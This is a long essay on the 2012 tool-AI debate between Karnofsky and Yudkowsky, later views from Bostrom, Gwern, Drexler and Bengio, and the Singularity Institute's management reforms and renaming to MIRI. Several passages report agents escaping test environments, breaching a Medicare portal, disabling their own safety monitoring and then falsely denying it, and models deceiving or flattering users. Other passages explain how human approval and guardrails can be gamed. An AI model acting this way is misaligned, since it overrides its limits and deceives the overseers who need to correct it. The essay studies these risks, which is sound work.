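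Like Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to understand an AI. He intended to keep parts of his own design readable while programmers developed it, and to slow the machine down so that they could follow the important events. He expected this to be perhaps 30 per cent of the total difficulty, and possibly the point where his plans would fail. Karnofsky expected ordinary engineering to make an AI understandable, but Yudkowsky thought it would take a special effort that hardly anyone else was planning.

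Karnofsky asked the institute for examples of existing software where building and testing a tool had failed and proof in advance had worked. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code, where developers can't wait until the product is in use to find mistakes. These are better comparisons than Google Maps or the Netflix program because their failures would be more serious, which is what matters here. But they don't quite meet the request, because programmers can test parts of such code in isolation, and when they rely on proof, they know precisely what they want the code to do.

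### What a person's approval adds

The tool proposal assumes that a plan is safer if a person approves it before it is carried out. Yudkowsky wrote that whoever decides to build a tool should understand, in technical terms, what is gained by sending plans through a human. He added that he had thought about this a good deal and had not made much progress on stating it precisely. This was a considerable gap in his reply. He had shown that approval could fail but did not estimate how often, and a safeguard that sometimes fails may still be worth having. In the comments he said that he did not mean to deny completely that a tool would be safer than an agent.

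The value of approval depends on where the bad plans come from. If they are ordinary mistakes, and reviewers catch nine out of ten, approval reduces the danger by a factor of ten. If the program searches for plans that reviewers will accept, the bad plans that reach them will mostly be ones they can't recognise as bad, and approval may achieve very little. Karnofsky's design belongs to the first case as long as it keeps the choice of plan separate from the reader's reaction. He never explained how to do this for a plan too complicated for any fixed display.

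Karnofsky's critics had not shown that an AGI must be an agent, the assumption he had originally asked the institute to defend. They argued that a safe tool would be hard to build and that people might not want to keep it as a tool. The second argument worried Karnofsky less than it worried Tallinn. In his last summary of the debate with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky wrote that the tool approach was probably both the faster and the safer way to develop a useful AGI. He thought the institute's theory would be of little value even if the tool approach turned out to be slower. His argument leaves out developers who want to be safe but believe they can't wait for a person to read each plan, and neither he nor Yudkowsky discussed what they should do.

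## How the tool AI argument has fared since 2012

Later writers gave much more attention to the careful developer who can't risk waiting for a person's approval. They also disputed whether a program could become very good at advising people without learning to act.

### Bostrom on powerful search

Bostrom briefly discussed tool AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the institute's subject to a wide audience. He began with the intuition behind Karnofsky's proposal, that people don't worry about flight control software the way they worry about a superintelligence, so they should build more flexible software of the same kind. He answered that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended. People survive these failures because the software is too weak to do much harm, so its record is weak evidence of how powerful software would behave. He also doubted that a collection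 of narrow programs could replace general intelligence, because the economy contains too many different tasks and they keep changing.

When programmers don't know how to do a task step by step, they can specify what counts as success and let the program search for a solution. Bostrom saw two dangers in a very powerful search. First, it might find a solution that meets the test in a disastrous way, and a person who followed that plan would cause the same disaster as an AI agent that carried it out. Second, a sophisticated program might also plan the search itself, and that plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it.

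His examples came from experiments in which programs evolve electronic circuits. One program had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that engineers considered indispensable. The researchers concluded that its design should not work. But the program had used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, which picked up signals from nearby personal computers.

The second danger requires a route from the search to the outside world. A program that can only display text may produce a plan to acquire more computers, but it can't carry out the plan itself. The oscillator suggests that designers can be wrong about which routes exist, as the testers were in the 2026 hacking incidents.

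Bostrom concluded that if agent-like behaviour might appear by accident, it could be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values stored separately from its beliefs so that people knew where to inspect them. Developers have not had that option, because today's neural networks do not store values separately from beliefs. Bostrom still thought systems that only answer questions had clear safety advantages, though they would give their operators great power.

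Armstrong had already warned that a tool's best plans would often involve using the AI again. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool that honestly reports the best plan may recommend turning the tool into an agent. The owner can still refuse, so the argument is about how tempting the advice would be.

### Why agents might win

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the longest case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Half of his argument is economic. He wrote that people want to be at their destination, and that directions are only a substitute. Human approval also limits how much a faster machine can help. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace.

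Human involvement may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking the wrong square.

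The other half of Gwern's argument is that a program learns faster when it can choose its own examples. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where a dose becomes harmful. It needs roughly 1,000 random examples to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern also cited the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human players' moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. He added a short proof that an agent need never be worse than a tool, because it can match the tool by only reporting whenever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it has no bearing on safety.

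Many of Gwern's examples are weaker evidence against Karnofsky than they appear. They include networks that choose which part of an image to examine and programs that choose their own training settings, but Karnofsky had no objection to choices made inside a computer. AlphaGo acted only in a simulated game, and Karnofsky had already explained in his emails why programs could teach themselves games that way.

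Language models have also complicated the argument about learning. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, acquired a wide range of abilities by learning to predict text, without taking any actions. Companies later used reinforcement learning to make such models much better at mathematics and programming, so Gwern was right that trial and error would matter, but it came after learning from text. GPT-3 also strengthened the worry that a tool might develop an agent's behaviour internally. Gwern had considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent, which it had learned to do by predicting text written by people with goals.

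Gwern's most awkward example for Karnofsky is Google Maps. Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to find out which version they use more, and their driving feeds back into the system. Gwern called the operation a "secret agent" that pursues traffic and advertising revenue. The part that plans routes may still only calculate them, but the company has a reason to adjust what people see. YouTube went further when it moved from predicting which video a person would watch next to choosing recommendations for their later effects. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube adopted this approach because it worked better, even though the program now chose its output for its effect on the viewer, which Karnofsky's design was supposed to avoid.

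### Drexler's services

The most thorough defence of something like tool AI came from the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation, design and programming. Each has a bounded task, and together they could do anything an AGI could. One service would be the development of new services, so AI could speed up its own progress through ordinary research and development, without any system rewriting itself. Some services would be agents, but with limited jobs.

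Drexler also answered the fear that an adviser would manipulate people. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to a patient, who has a 40 per cent chance of accepting it if the adviser describes the side effects honestly and a 90 per cent chance if the adviser hides them. An adviser that maximises expected results compares 0.4 × 10 = 4 with 0.9 × 10 = 9 and hides the side effects. An adviser that maximises the value of the treatment *if the patient accepts it* gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by lying. This is the difference between Armstrong's version of a tool and Karnofsky's, and Drexler showed that designers could deliberately choose the safer one.

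He did not think they necessarily would. Developers who compete for users have a reason to build advisers whose advice is appealing, just as news outlets gain from stories that attract attention, whether or not they are true. His rule removes the incentive to mislead people, but it doesn't help them understand a complicated plan, so they still depend on the adviser's estimates of costs and risks.

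Drexler had a partial answer to the pressure for speed. In missile defence and high-frequency trading, people have to let machines act because seconds matter. But a strategic plan may take years to carry out, and its quality matters more than how quickly someone chose it. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so he expected senior leaders to keep the final choice. This seems right about heads of government, but most decisions are neither that urgent nor that strategic. A programmer who lets an agent edit 200 files unsupervised does so because reading every change is tedious, not because an enemy might act first.

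Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that several services working together might start to behave like such an agent. By 2023 he also thought that language models had weakened part of his case. He had expected general ability to come from combining many specialised systems, but a single model could now translate, write code and give medical advice. He still saw no good reason to build one powerful agent when a system of limited ones could do the same work, but he thought people probably would anyway.

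### The predictions of 2011 and 2012

| Expectation | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky: general AI would first serve as an adviser | Correct about the first widely used language models, which mostly answered people |
| Karnofsky: AI would be very useful before it could improve itself unaided | Correct |
| Karnofsky: people would let software act only once they were very confident it was safe | Wrong |
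| Tallinn: a short "master" program could turn a tool into an agent | Correct |
| Yudkowsky: people would struggle to read the reasoning of capable systems | Mostly correct |
| Yudkowsky: programmers would leave people out wherever human advice cost too much | Mostly correct |
| The institute: AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code | Not the route to today's broadly capable models |

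What Karnofsky got right and what he got wrong involve the same systems. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was close to what he had described because it displayed an answer and left the rest to the user. But by then people had been trying to turn such models into agents for more than two years. Gwern recalls that someone connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of getting access in June 2020. Companies later gave their own models access to web browsers, files and passwords, while their researchers were still publishing evidence that nobody could reliably control the models' behavior.

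The method was almost the same as Tallinn's loop, but the program also shows the model the result of each action before asking for the next. Karnofsky had expected people to remove supervision gradually, as each kind of request proved reliable. Some coding agents ask permission before running a command, but they also let the user turn this off, and a user may do so out of impatience as easily as because the agent has proved reliable.

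Armies have moved in the same direction. American officials insisted that a person would always authorise a drone's attack, but *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that by 2019 Pentagon documents had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards.

Yudkowsky was right about opacity in the sense that matters most for safety, since nobody can inspect the inside of a large model and read why it recommends a plan. He did not foresee how much training on human text would help with the communication problem. In his example of the burning house, an AI would not know which effects of a plan mattered to its user. A language model can discuss the grandmother and her music collection in plain English because it has read a great deal about what people value. But its explanation may not match the process that produced its answer, so he was right to distinguish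 a readable report from a machine whose workings can be read.

His expectations about self-modification have fared worse. Developers built broadly capable models without first having to solve the problem of how a program could safely rewrite its own source code, and AI now helps improve AI roughly as Drexler described.

### Whether a system that only reports can mislead

Chatbots are a good test of Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because a chatbot without access to other software can only report.

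Developers first train such a model to predict human writing, which contains plenty of lies and flattery. Then they train it on human feedback, which rewards sentences for their effect on a reader. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, which is nearly enough to justify Drexler's fear about competition.

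Gwern notes that the people who judge answers for OpenAI are also easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or that covers subjects they don't know. A model trained on their judgements can learn to give convincing answers when correct ones are harder to produce, even if nobody wants it to deceive.

These findings refute the hope that a system is honest simply because it can't act, but not Karnofsky's argument about the program he described, which scores actions without taking into account how a sentence will affect its reader. A chatbot can mislead its user without planning to take over anything, and perhaps without wanting anything at all. The danger arises when people choose reports by how readers respond, which happened in training rather than in the program's instructions. Nobody has built a general adviser of Karnofsky's kind that avoids this danger.

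Some deception looks more deliberate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which leading models deceived people, and evidence that current systems tend to become more prone to this as developers train them with more computing power. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author and a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, attributes the deception to the usual training methods, which he says teach a model to imitate people or to please them, either of which can produce dishonesty. The automated researchers described earlier trained away known forms of deception and flattery, so training can partly fix the problem where someone can measure it.

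### Agents in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the training behind this success also creates the danger, because learning to solve harder problems makes a model more persistent and more willing to take the initiative, whatever its makers would prefer. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. Companies also make their models more autonomous on purpose, because customers want it.

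Agents sometimes go well beyond what anyone asked. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not hear about the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

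In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection, and had coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. These reports show that such things happen but not how often, and companies run agents an enormous number of times.

The incidents count against Karnofsky's forecast that people would keep AI under close control, but they support his claim that tools would be safer. If the model could only have displayed the commands for entering the Medicare portal, a person would have had to run them, and most people would have asked why first.

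### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues have revived the idea of a system that understands the world without acting on it. They call it "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. They propose using it as a research assistant, as a safer way to develop more advanced AI, and as a guardrail that blocks an agent's planned actions if they are too risky.

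The guardrail would consider many theories at once. If T is a theory and D is the data, the chance that an action causes harm is the sum, over all theories, of P(T | D) × P(harm | action, T). Suppose it has three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is routine | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| It has a minor side effect | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
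| It disables a safety system | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The total is about 3.3 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would report 0.1 per cent and let it through.

Several parts of the design answer objections from 2012. Yudkowsky had worried about forecasts that come true because someone reads them, like the one that drives a patient to despair. Scientist AI could predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so changing real events wouldn't make its forecasts more accurate. Its training would not depend on results in the real world, which removes the usual reason to learn how to influence people. Bengio and colleagues also dispute the claim that only an agent can learn efficiently, arguing that a system can calculate which experiment would be most informative and leave someone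 else to carry it out.

A machine that checks another machine also avoids much of the delay that worried Tallinn and Gwern, because nobody has to read each plan. In this respect the guardrail improves on Karnofsky's proposal, which relied on human approval. But it protects less completely, because it lets agents act and tries to catch the dangerous ones.

Scientist AI also depends on the single step of general prediction in Karnofsky's argument, which Tallinn had complained was a "rug" covering all the problems. Its training has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it, making it both safer and more accurate. But any real network will only approximate that solution, and an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will permit may find the cases where the approximation is poor. Someone also has to say what counts as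 harm. Bengio's team concedes that it seems impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case, which is close to what Yudkowsky said about values. They can at least ask the system about harm in ordinary language, which was not practical in 2012.

The design also cannot stop people from misusing it. Anyone who attached Tallinn's loop to a good enough Scientist AI would have an agent with an excellent understanding of the world, and would not have to keep the guardrail.

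Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a non-agentic AI that would watch other companies' models, judge their actions and block some of them. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million to speed up the work. The money shows that governments take the idea seriously, but only tests against capable agents that are trying to get past the AI could show that it works. In November, Be Giant still described the AI as being built.

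Others want to keep the most dangerous agents from existing at all. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called for powerful tools instead of autonomous AGI. He thought the danger came from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and proposed strict legal limits on that combination. The limits would allow a superhuman chess program or protein predictor, because it lacks generality and autonomy. This proposal is closer to Karnofsky's original hope than a guardrail is. It also answers the argument about competition, since a company can wait for a person without falling behind if its rivals must wait too. But governments would have to enforce the limits on everyone, which Goertzel and Pitt had thought hopeless. Governments would also have to decide when a tool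 has become an agent, although the same model can be either, depending on a few lines of code around it.

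## Was the institute fit for the task it had set itself?

Even a donor who rejected Karnofsky's arguments about tools and agents had to decide whether the institute's staff could do the work. GiveWell could judge a bed-net charity mostly by the trials of the nets, but it had no such evidence for the institute, so Karnofsky said he could not avoid giving heavy weight to his impression of its staff. He knew this might look mean-spirited, but he thought they would rather hear the whole truth than have their feelings spared, and he meant that as high praise. He used only information the institute had made public.

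He also warned that people expect too much of an unproven organisation because they compare it with organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded.

A commenter under Muehlhauser's July reply similarly argued that calling a group exceptionally good at turning money into a lower risk of extinction is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Someone answered that large consequences don't make a claim improbable. Global warming has enormous consequences, yet standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat. That is a good answer about the danger from AI but a poor one about the institute, because most small groups that take on a very hard problem fail, whatever the stakes. Donors did need strong evidence that this one was different.

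### Arguments, endorsements and tests

Karnofsky had read a very large share of what the institute had published and had never found a clear response to his three main objections. Because the institute wanted to alert people to the risks of AI, he took its failure to argue clearly as evidence against its competence. Muehlhauser agreed in part. He said the institute and Bostrom's group at Oxford had worked out far more in conversation than they had written down, and that Bostrom's forthcoming book would take at least two years and cover only a small part of it. His reply explains why writing is slow, but not why the institute had put so much effort into other writing, such as the Sequences, which by Muehlhauser's count ran to more than a million words.

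Karnofsky also thought that if the institute had argued such important claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the Singularity Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions, not from a theory of Friendliness. Either might have supported the institute because he liked its conference. Karnofsky said a clear public statement from them in favour of Friendliness theory would change his view somewhat.

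Muehlhauser accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's work. According to a commenter, he had also said that Moshe Looks, the head of Google's AGI team, was now a supporter and quite concerned about safety. If so, that counts for more than Thiel's money, because Looks could judge the technical claims and act on them.

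The complaint about tests was harder to answer. Karnofsky believed that charities often fail because they get no signal when they are doing badly. A company that makes a bad product loses customers, but a charity can keep its donors for years without achieving anything. He wanted the institute to put itself under similar pressure, for instance by inventing something harmless that people would pay for. Its new strategic plan contained basic goals, such as designing a website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers, but he saw no clear measure by which the institute was committing to be judged.

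Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would distract the institute from its main work, and that nobody gets quick feedback on a forecast about the next 30 years. He added that Bostrom's group did the same kind of forecasting and had still won awards and published many peer-reviewed papers. His example shows that outside tests were available, though none could establish whether a theory of Friendliness was correct.

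One of the institute's activities, the Singularity Summit, did face a market. *SIAI* (2011), a Less Wrong post by an outsider who had gone through the institute's tax returns, reports that the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. By 2010 the Summit was making a surplus. The surplus was evidence that the institute could run a conference, but not that it could solve a mathematical problem.

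### A belief in superior rationality

The institute and its supporters often implied that they understood rationality unusually well, or were unusually rational themselves. Karnofsky had seen no good evidence of either. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he wrote that essays about rationality don't show that their author is unusually rational, any more than essays about what makes a good basketball player show that their author can play. Better evidence would be a successful business, a prestigious prize, a clear innovation, or wealth and power. Yudkowsky himself had warned against defining the rationalist as anyone but the person smiling on top of "a giant heap of utility".

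Karnofsky worried about what such a belief does to a group. When outsiders reject its arguments, the group can sharpen or re-examine them, or it can decide that the outsiders are less rational. He thought the institute often did the second. A group that does this learns nothing from the rejection, and may come to hire and listen only to people who already agree with it. This would be bad for any charity, but it was especially dangerous for the institute, which could not test its theory on a real AGI and so depended on critics to find its mistakes.

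Muehlhauser answered that cognitive scientists use "rationality" to mean choosing well given one's evidence and goals, so someone can be rational and still fail. He thought the institute's staff were more rational than most people. But he conceded that they, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He had argued within the institute for launching a separate group to teach rationality, partly because the staff needed the training too.

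One commenter suggested that people could study rationality for years and still run a charity badly because research on the subject concentrates on obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Avoiding such errors is a real skill, but they are hardly anyone's biggest problem. Another participant, who wrote as an insider, wondered whether the staff were any better at general rationality than someone who had kept a small business going for five years.

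### Work that seemed remote from the goal

Karnofsky thought the institute spent most of its time on things other than Friendly AI. Its core staff wrote for Less Wrong and trained people in rationality, and Yudkowsky was working on popular books. The number of publications per person seemed low to him. The list of papers and talks for 2009 in *SIAI* supports him. Five of its ten entries are talks, and four of those took place at the institute's own Summit.

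Muehlhauser thought this question was easy to answer. In his view, the institute lacked both the money for a Friendly AI team and the exceptional mathematicians to join it, so it first had to build a movement that could supply both. Less Wrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction were ways of doing that.

The plan was sensible, but a group can follow such a plan forever. One commenter asked how donors could know that their money wouldn't just pay for more movement-building, since people stuck on a hard problem naturally drift into supporting work. Karnofsky had a similar concern that if the institute's main activity was spreading rationality in the hope that rational people would support it, it was even more important to test whether its views came from superior rationality.

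### The theft

Karnofsky was also bothered by the theft of $118,803 from the institute, 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget that year. He wrote that a theft of that size in such a small organisation showed a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both. He had found no satisfactory public account of what had happened or how the legal case was going.

Karnofsky dated the loss to 2009, while Muehlhauser wrote in May 2012 that it happened in 2010. It almost certainly happened in 2009. According to *SIAI*, the institute reported the loss in its tax return for 2009, and Vassar emailed supporters about it that December. Muehlhauser also gave the year as 2009 in his July reply. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database page on the institute's tax filings, lists the 2009 return but gives no figures from it.

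The institute blamed a contractor whose job required access to its accounts. An early crime report had put the loss at $51,000, less than half the final figure. By May 2012 the institute had won court judgments for much of the money and was seeking the rest.

The board had discussed whether to disclose the theft. A participant who knew of the discussion said the board expected donors to react badly but felt it owed them honesty and didn't want a secret that someone could expose. The participant had also read that people who embezzle from charities typically move through several before one will accept the embarrassment of prosecuting. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. The institute deserves some credit for disclosing the theft, though that doesn't excuse the weak controls that allowed it.

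A reader's friend who was studying accounting was surprised to find no sign of an independent audit, and said he would never give to a charity without one. Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant prepared the tax returns, but that the books, more than two years after the theft, were not yet in good enough order for an audit. He was interviewing bookkeepers, and offered to let donors earmark gifts for the cost.

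### The reforms that began in September 2011

Before Karnofsky published his post, Muehlhauser had agreed that its complaints about the institute's past competence were largely correct. Karnofsky took this as a significant point in the institute's favour and quoted it at the top. Muehlhauser's main reply in May was a long comment listing what had changed since September 2011, when he joined as a research fellow and Helm as director of development. He became executive director that November. These are some of the changes:

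| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| No strategic plan | A plan with input from all staff, approved by the board |
| Very little news about current work | Monthly progress reports |
| No donor database, or a broken one | A comprehensive one |
| Little monitoring of the bank accounts | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking them |
| The accountant's recommendations ignored | Work under way to follow them |
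| No list of research problems | A long list with references |
| Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |

Muehlhauser was modest about these improvements, writing that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Some of them predated his list. Willey, who joined in December 2009, had set up what he called a "real" board, which began to meet monthly in February 2010. She started monthly financial reports that December and helped cancel programmes that achieved little for their cost.

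The rise in publications came partly from a new way of working. Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development. He directed the research and wrote the final drafts, while remote collaborators worked 80 to 95 per cent of the hours. This was an efficient way to explain the institute's existing ideas to academics, but it was less likely to produce new ones. One commenter who found the papers' conclusions obvious had been inclined to class them as outreach.

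### Whether the trouble was money or competence

Yudkowsky said that these improvements could not have happened without more funding than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He pointed out that the list of research problems had taken 16 hours to write, and that several new websites and bibliographies had taken 10 to 25 hours each. Staff worklogs and a donor database cost very little. Better accounting and a new website cost more, but less than other things the institute had paid for, such as Goertzel's AGI research and apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

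Yudkowsky answered with a short list of things that did cost money: Willey, Muehlhauser, Helm, the new rationality group and "trying things until something worked". Muehlhauser wrote that a reasonably rational person doesn't work that way. He had no management experience himself, but he had read what experts said about each problem, asked people who had solved it before and done what they told him. Much of his list came straight from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He concluded that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

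Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He had known that he couldn't run the organisation, so he had handed it to people he hoped could while he worked on theory and wrote the Sequences. They had not succeeded either. Donations had kept the institute running long enough to find Muehlhauser, and let it take the risk of paying him before anyone knew he would become executive director. Yudkowsky had even read the *Dummies* guide in 2000, when he was founding the institute. After talking to him, Muehlhauser thought more highly of his rationality, because several apparent blunders now looked less foreseeable.

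Other insiders described people working hard on the wrong things. Salamon had read *Dummies*-style books too, but on management and personal productivity. Staff had started a strategic plan several times, spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on it in total and never finished. One participant recalled that visiting fellows earned points for writing conference papers and popular Less Wrong posts, but none for improving the organisation. When this person offered to help the institute directly, they were told that someone so competent should start another business.

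Once Yudkowsky had clarified his view, the two men's accounts were mostly compatible. Funding kept the institute running through the years when it had no strategic plan, but didn't produce the plan itself. This is not very reassuring for a donor, because most charities run that badly don't have a funder like Peter Thiel to support them until the right person arrives.

A commenter who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and two smaller charities grow from small groups of enthusiasts into professional organisations thought the institute was quite normal. Such groups often need years to make the change, and the solutions look obvious only afterwards. This is a good defence of the people involved, but it also supports Karnofsky's point about rationality. A group that understood decision-making much better than other people should not have needed 11 years to learn what it could have read in a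 beginners' guide.

It is less clear what this implies about the institute's research. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and he was surely right that choosing the right mathematical problems is a different skill. One commenter suggested that if the institute had ignored well-understood advice on running a charity, it might also be ignoring something basic when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Someone else doubted that the two were closely connected. Donors can learn almost nothing from the bookkeeping about whether a proof is correct, but the failure to ask advisers for advice is more relevant, because asking the right outsiders is also how researchers find out that they are working on the wrong problem.

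### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Over the following year the institute gave up most of the activities that Karnofsky considered remote from its goal. He had noted in May 2012 that it was spinning off a group to teach rationality. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes this group, the Center for Applied Rationality, as already separate. On 6 December, Singularity University (2012), an unrelated Californian organisation, announced that it had bought the institute's Singularity Summit.

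As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name because the similar names could have confused people. On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its new website followed at the end of February. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) says that the design reflected a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

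In the December newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. By then the Singularity Institute counted more than 30 research papers as its own, and it planned to spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. It had already tried the new approach from 11 to 18 November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from Google met for what MIRI (2013) later called its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection.

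The change also appears in the tax filings that ProPublica has collected:

| Year | Contributions | Income from programmes | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
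| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $21,947 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |

Programme income, which had come mainly from the Summit, almost disappeared in 2013, and spending fell by nearly half. At the end of 2011 the institute had reserves for about five months at that year's rate of spending. Two years later it had enough for two and a half years, partly because it was spending less. Asset sales also brought in about $700,000 over 2012 and 2013, though the filing summaries do not show what the institute sold.

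Contributions rose by about half in 2012, the year in which Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money and Muehlhauser publicly described how badly the institute had been run. Muehlhauser had worried that detailed explanations might put supporters off by giving them more to disagree with. Nobody can know from the figures what donors would have given if neither man had written anything, but the rise makes it unlikely that candour did the institute much harm.

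Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director at the start of June 2015. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says people credit Muehlhauser with turning the institute around and improving its reputation with donors. Contributions later became much larger and more erratic. According to ProPublica, they were $25.8 million in 2021 but only about $600,000 in 2024, when the institute spent $6.5 million and still had $15.2 million in net assets.

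### How much the critique changed

The reforms began eight months before Karnofsky's post appeared, so the post can't have caused them, and he didn't claim that it had. He mentioned the strategic plan and the monthly reports, had a generally good impression of the new leaders and expected some improvement in the coming years. He had already raised the lack of endorsements and outside tests in his February 2011 interview, so his criticism may have had some influence before the post. But Muehlhauser didn't arrive until that April, and by his own account the ideas for the reforms came from beginners' guides and people who had run charities.

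The turn to research is a better candidate for an effect of Karnofsky's post, because it came within seven months and addressed one of the post's main complaints. But the institute had its own reason for the timing. Muehlhauser had argued in July that movement-building was preparation for research, and in December he announced that the preparation was far enough along. Karnofsky's criticism may have hastened a change the institute already intended to make.

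The post's clearest effect was on what the institute's leaders said in public. Within days, its executive director, Muehlhauser, said that the institute had neglected the basics for 11 years, and its founder admitted that he had never been able to run it. Muehlhauser later reported that the board had not fired, reprimanded or even questioned him for his comments. This is some evidence, at least where the criticism concerned management, against Karnofsky's view that the group explained criticism away.

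The institute conceded much less about the theory itself. Its new workshops brought its work closer to its stated goal, but they still dealt with the mathematics of self-rewriting programs, which Karnofsky expected to prove irrelevant. Donors could use the better accounts and monthly reports to see how the institute was spending their money, but not to judge whether he was right about the mathematics.

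## What the critics and the institute came to think later

Karnofsky kept questioning the institute after 2012, but within four years he supported much of what he had rejected. Goertzel kept his basic position. The institute eventually gave up the research it had been most excited about, but became more certain of the danger.

### Two conversations with the institute

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss the institute's strategy. Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, also took part. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Karnofsky admits that he often complained to Amodei and Steinhardt about the institute's strategy without really knowing what it was doing or why.

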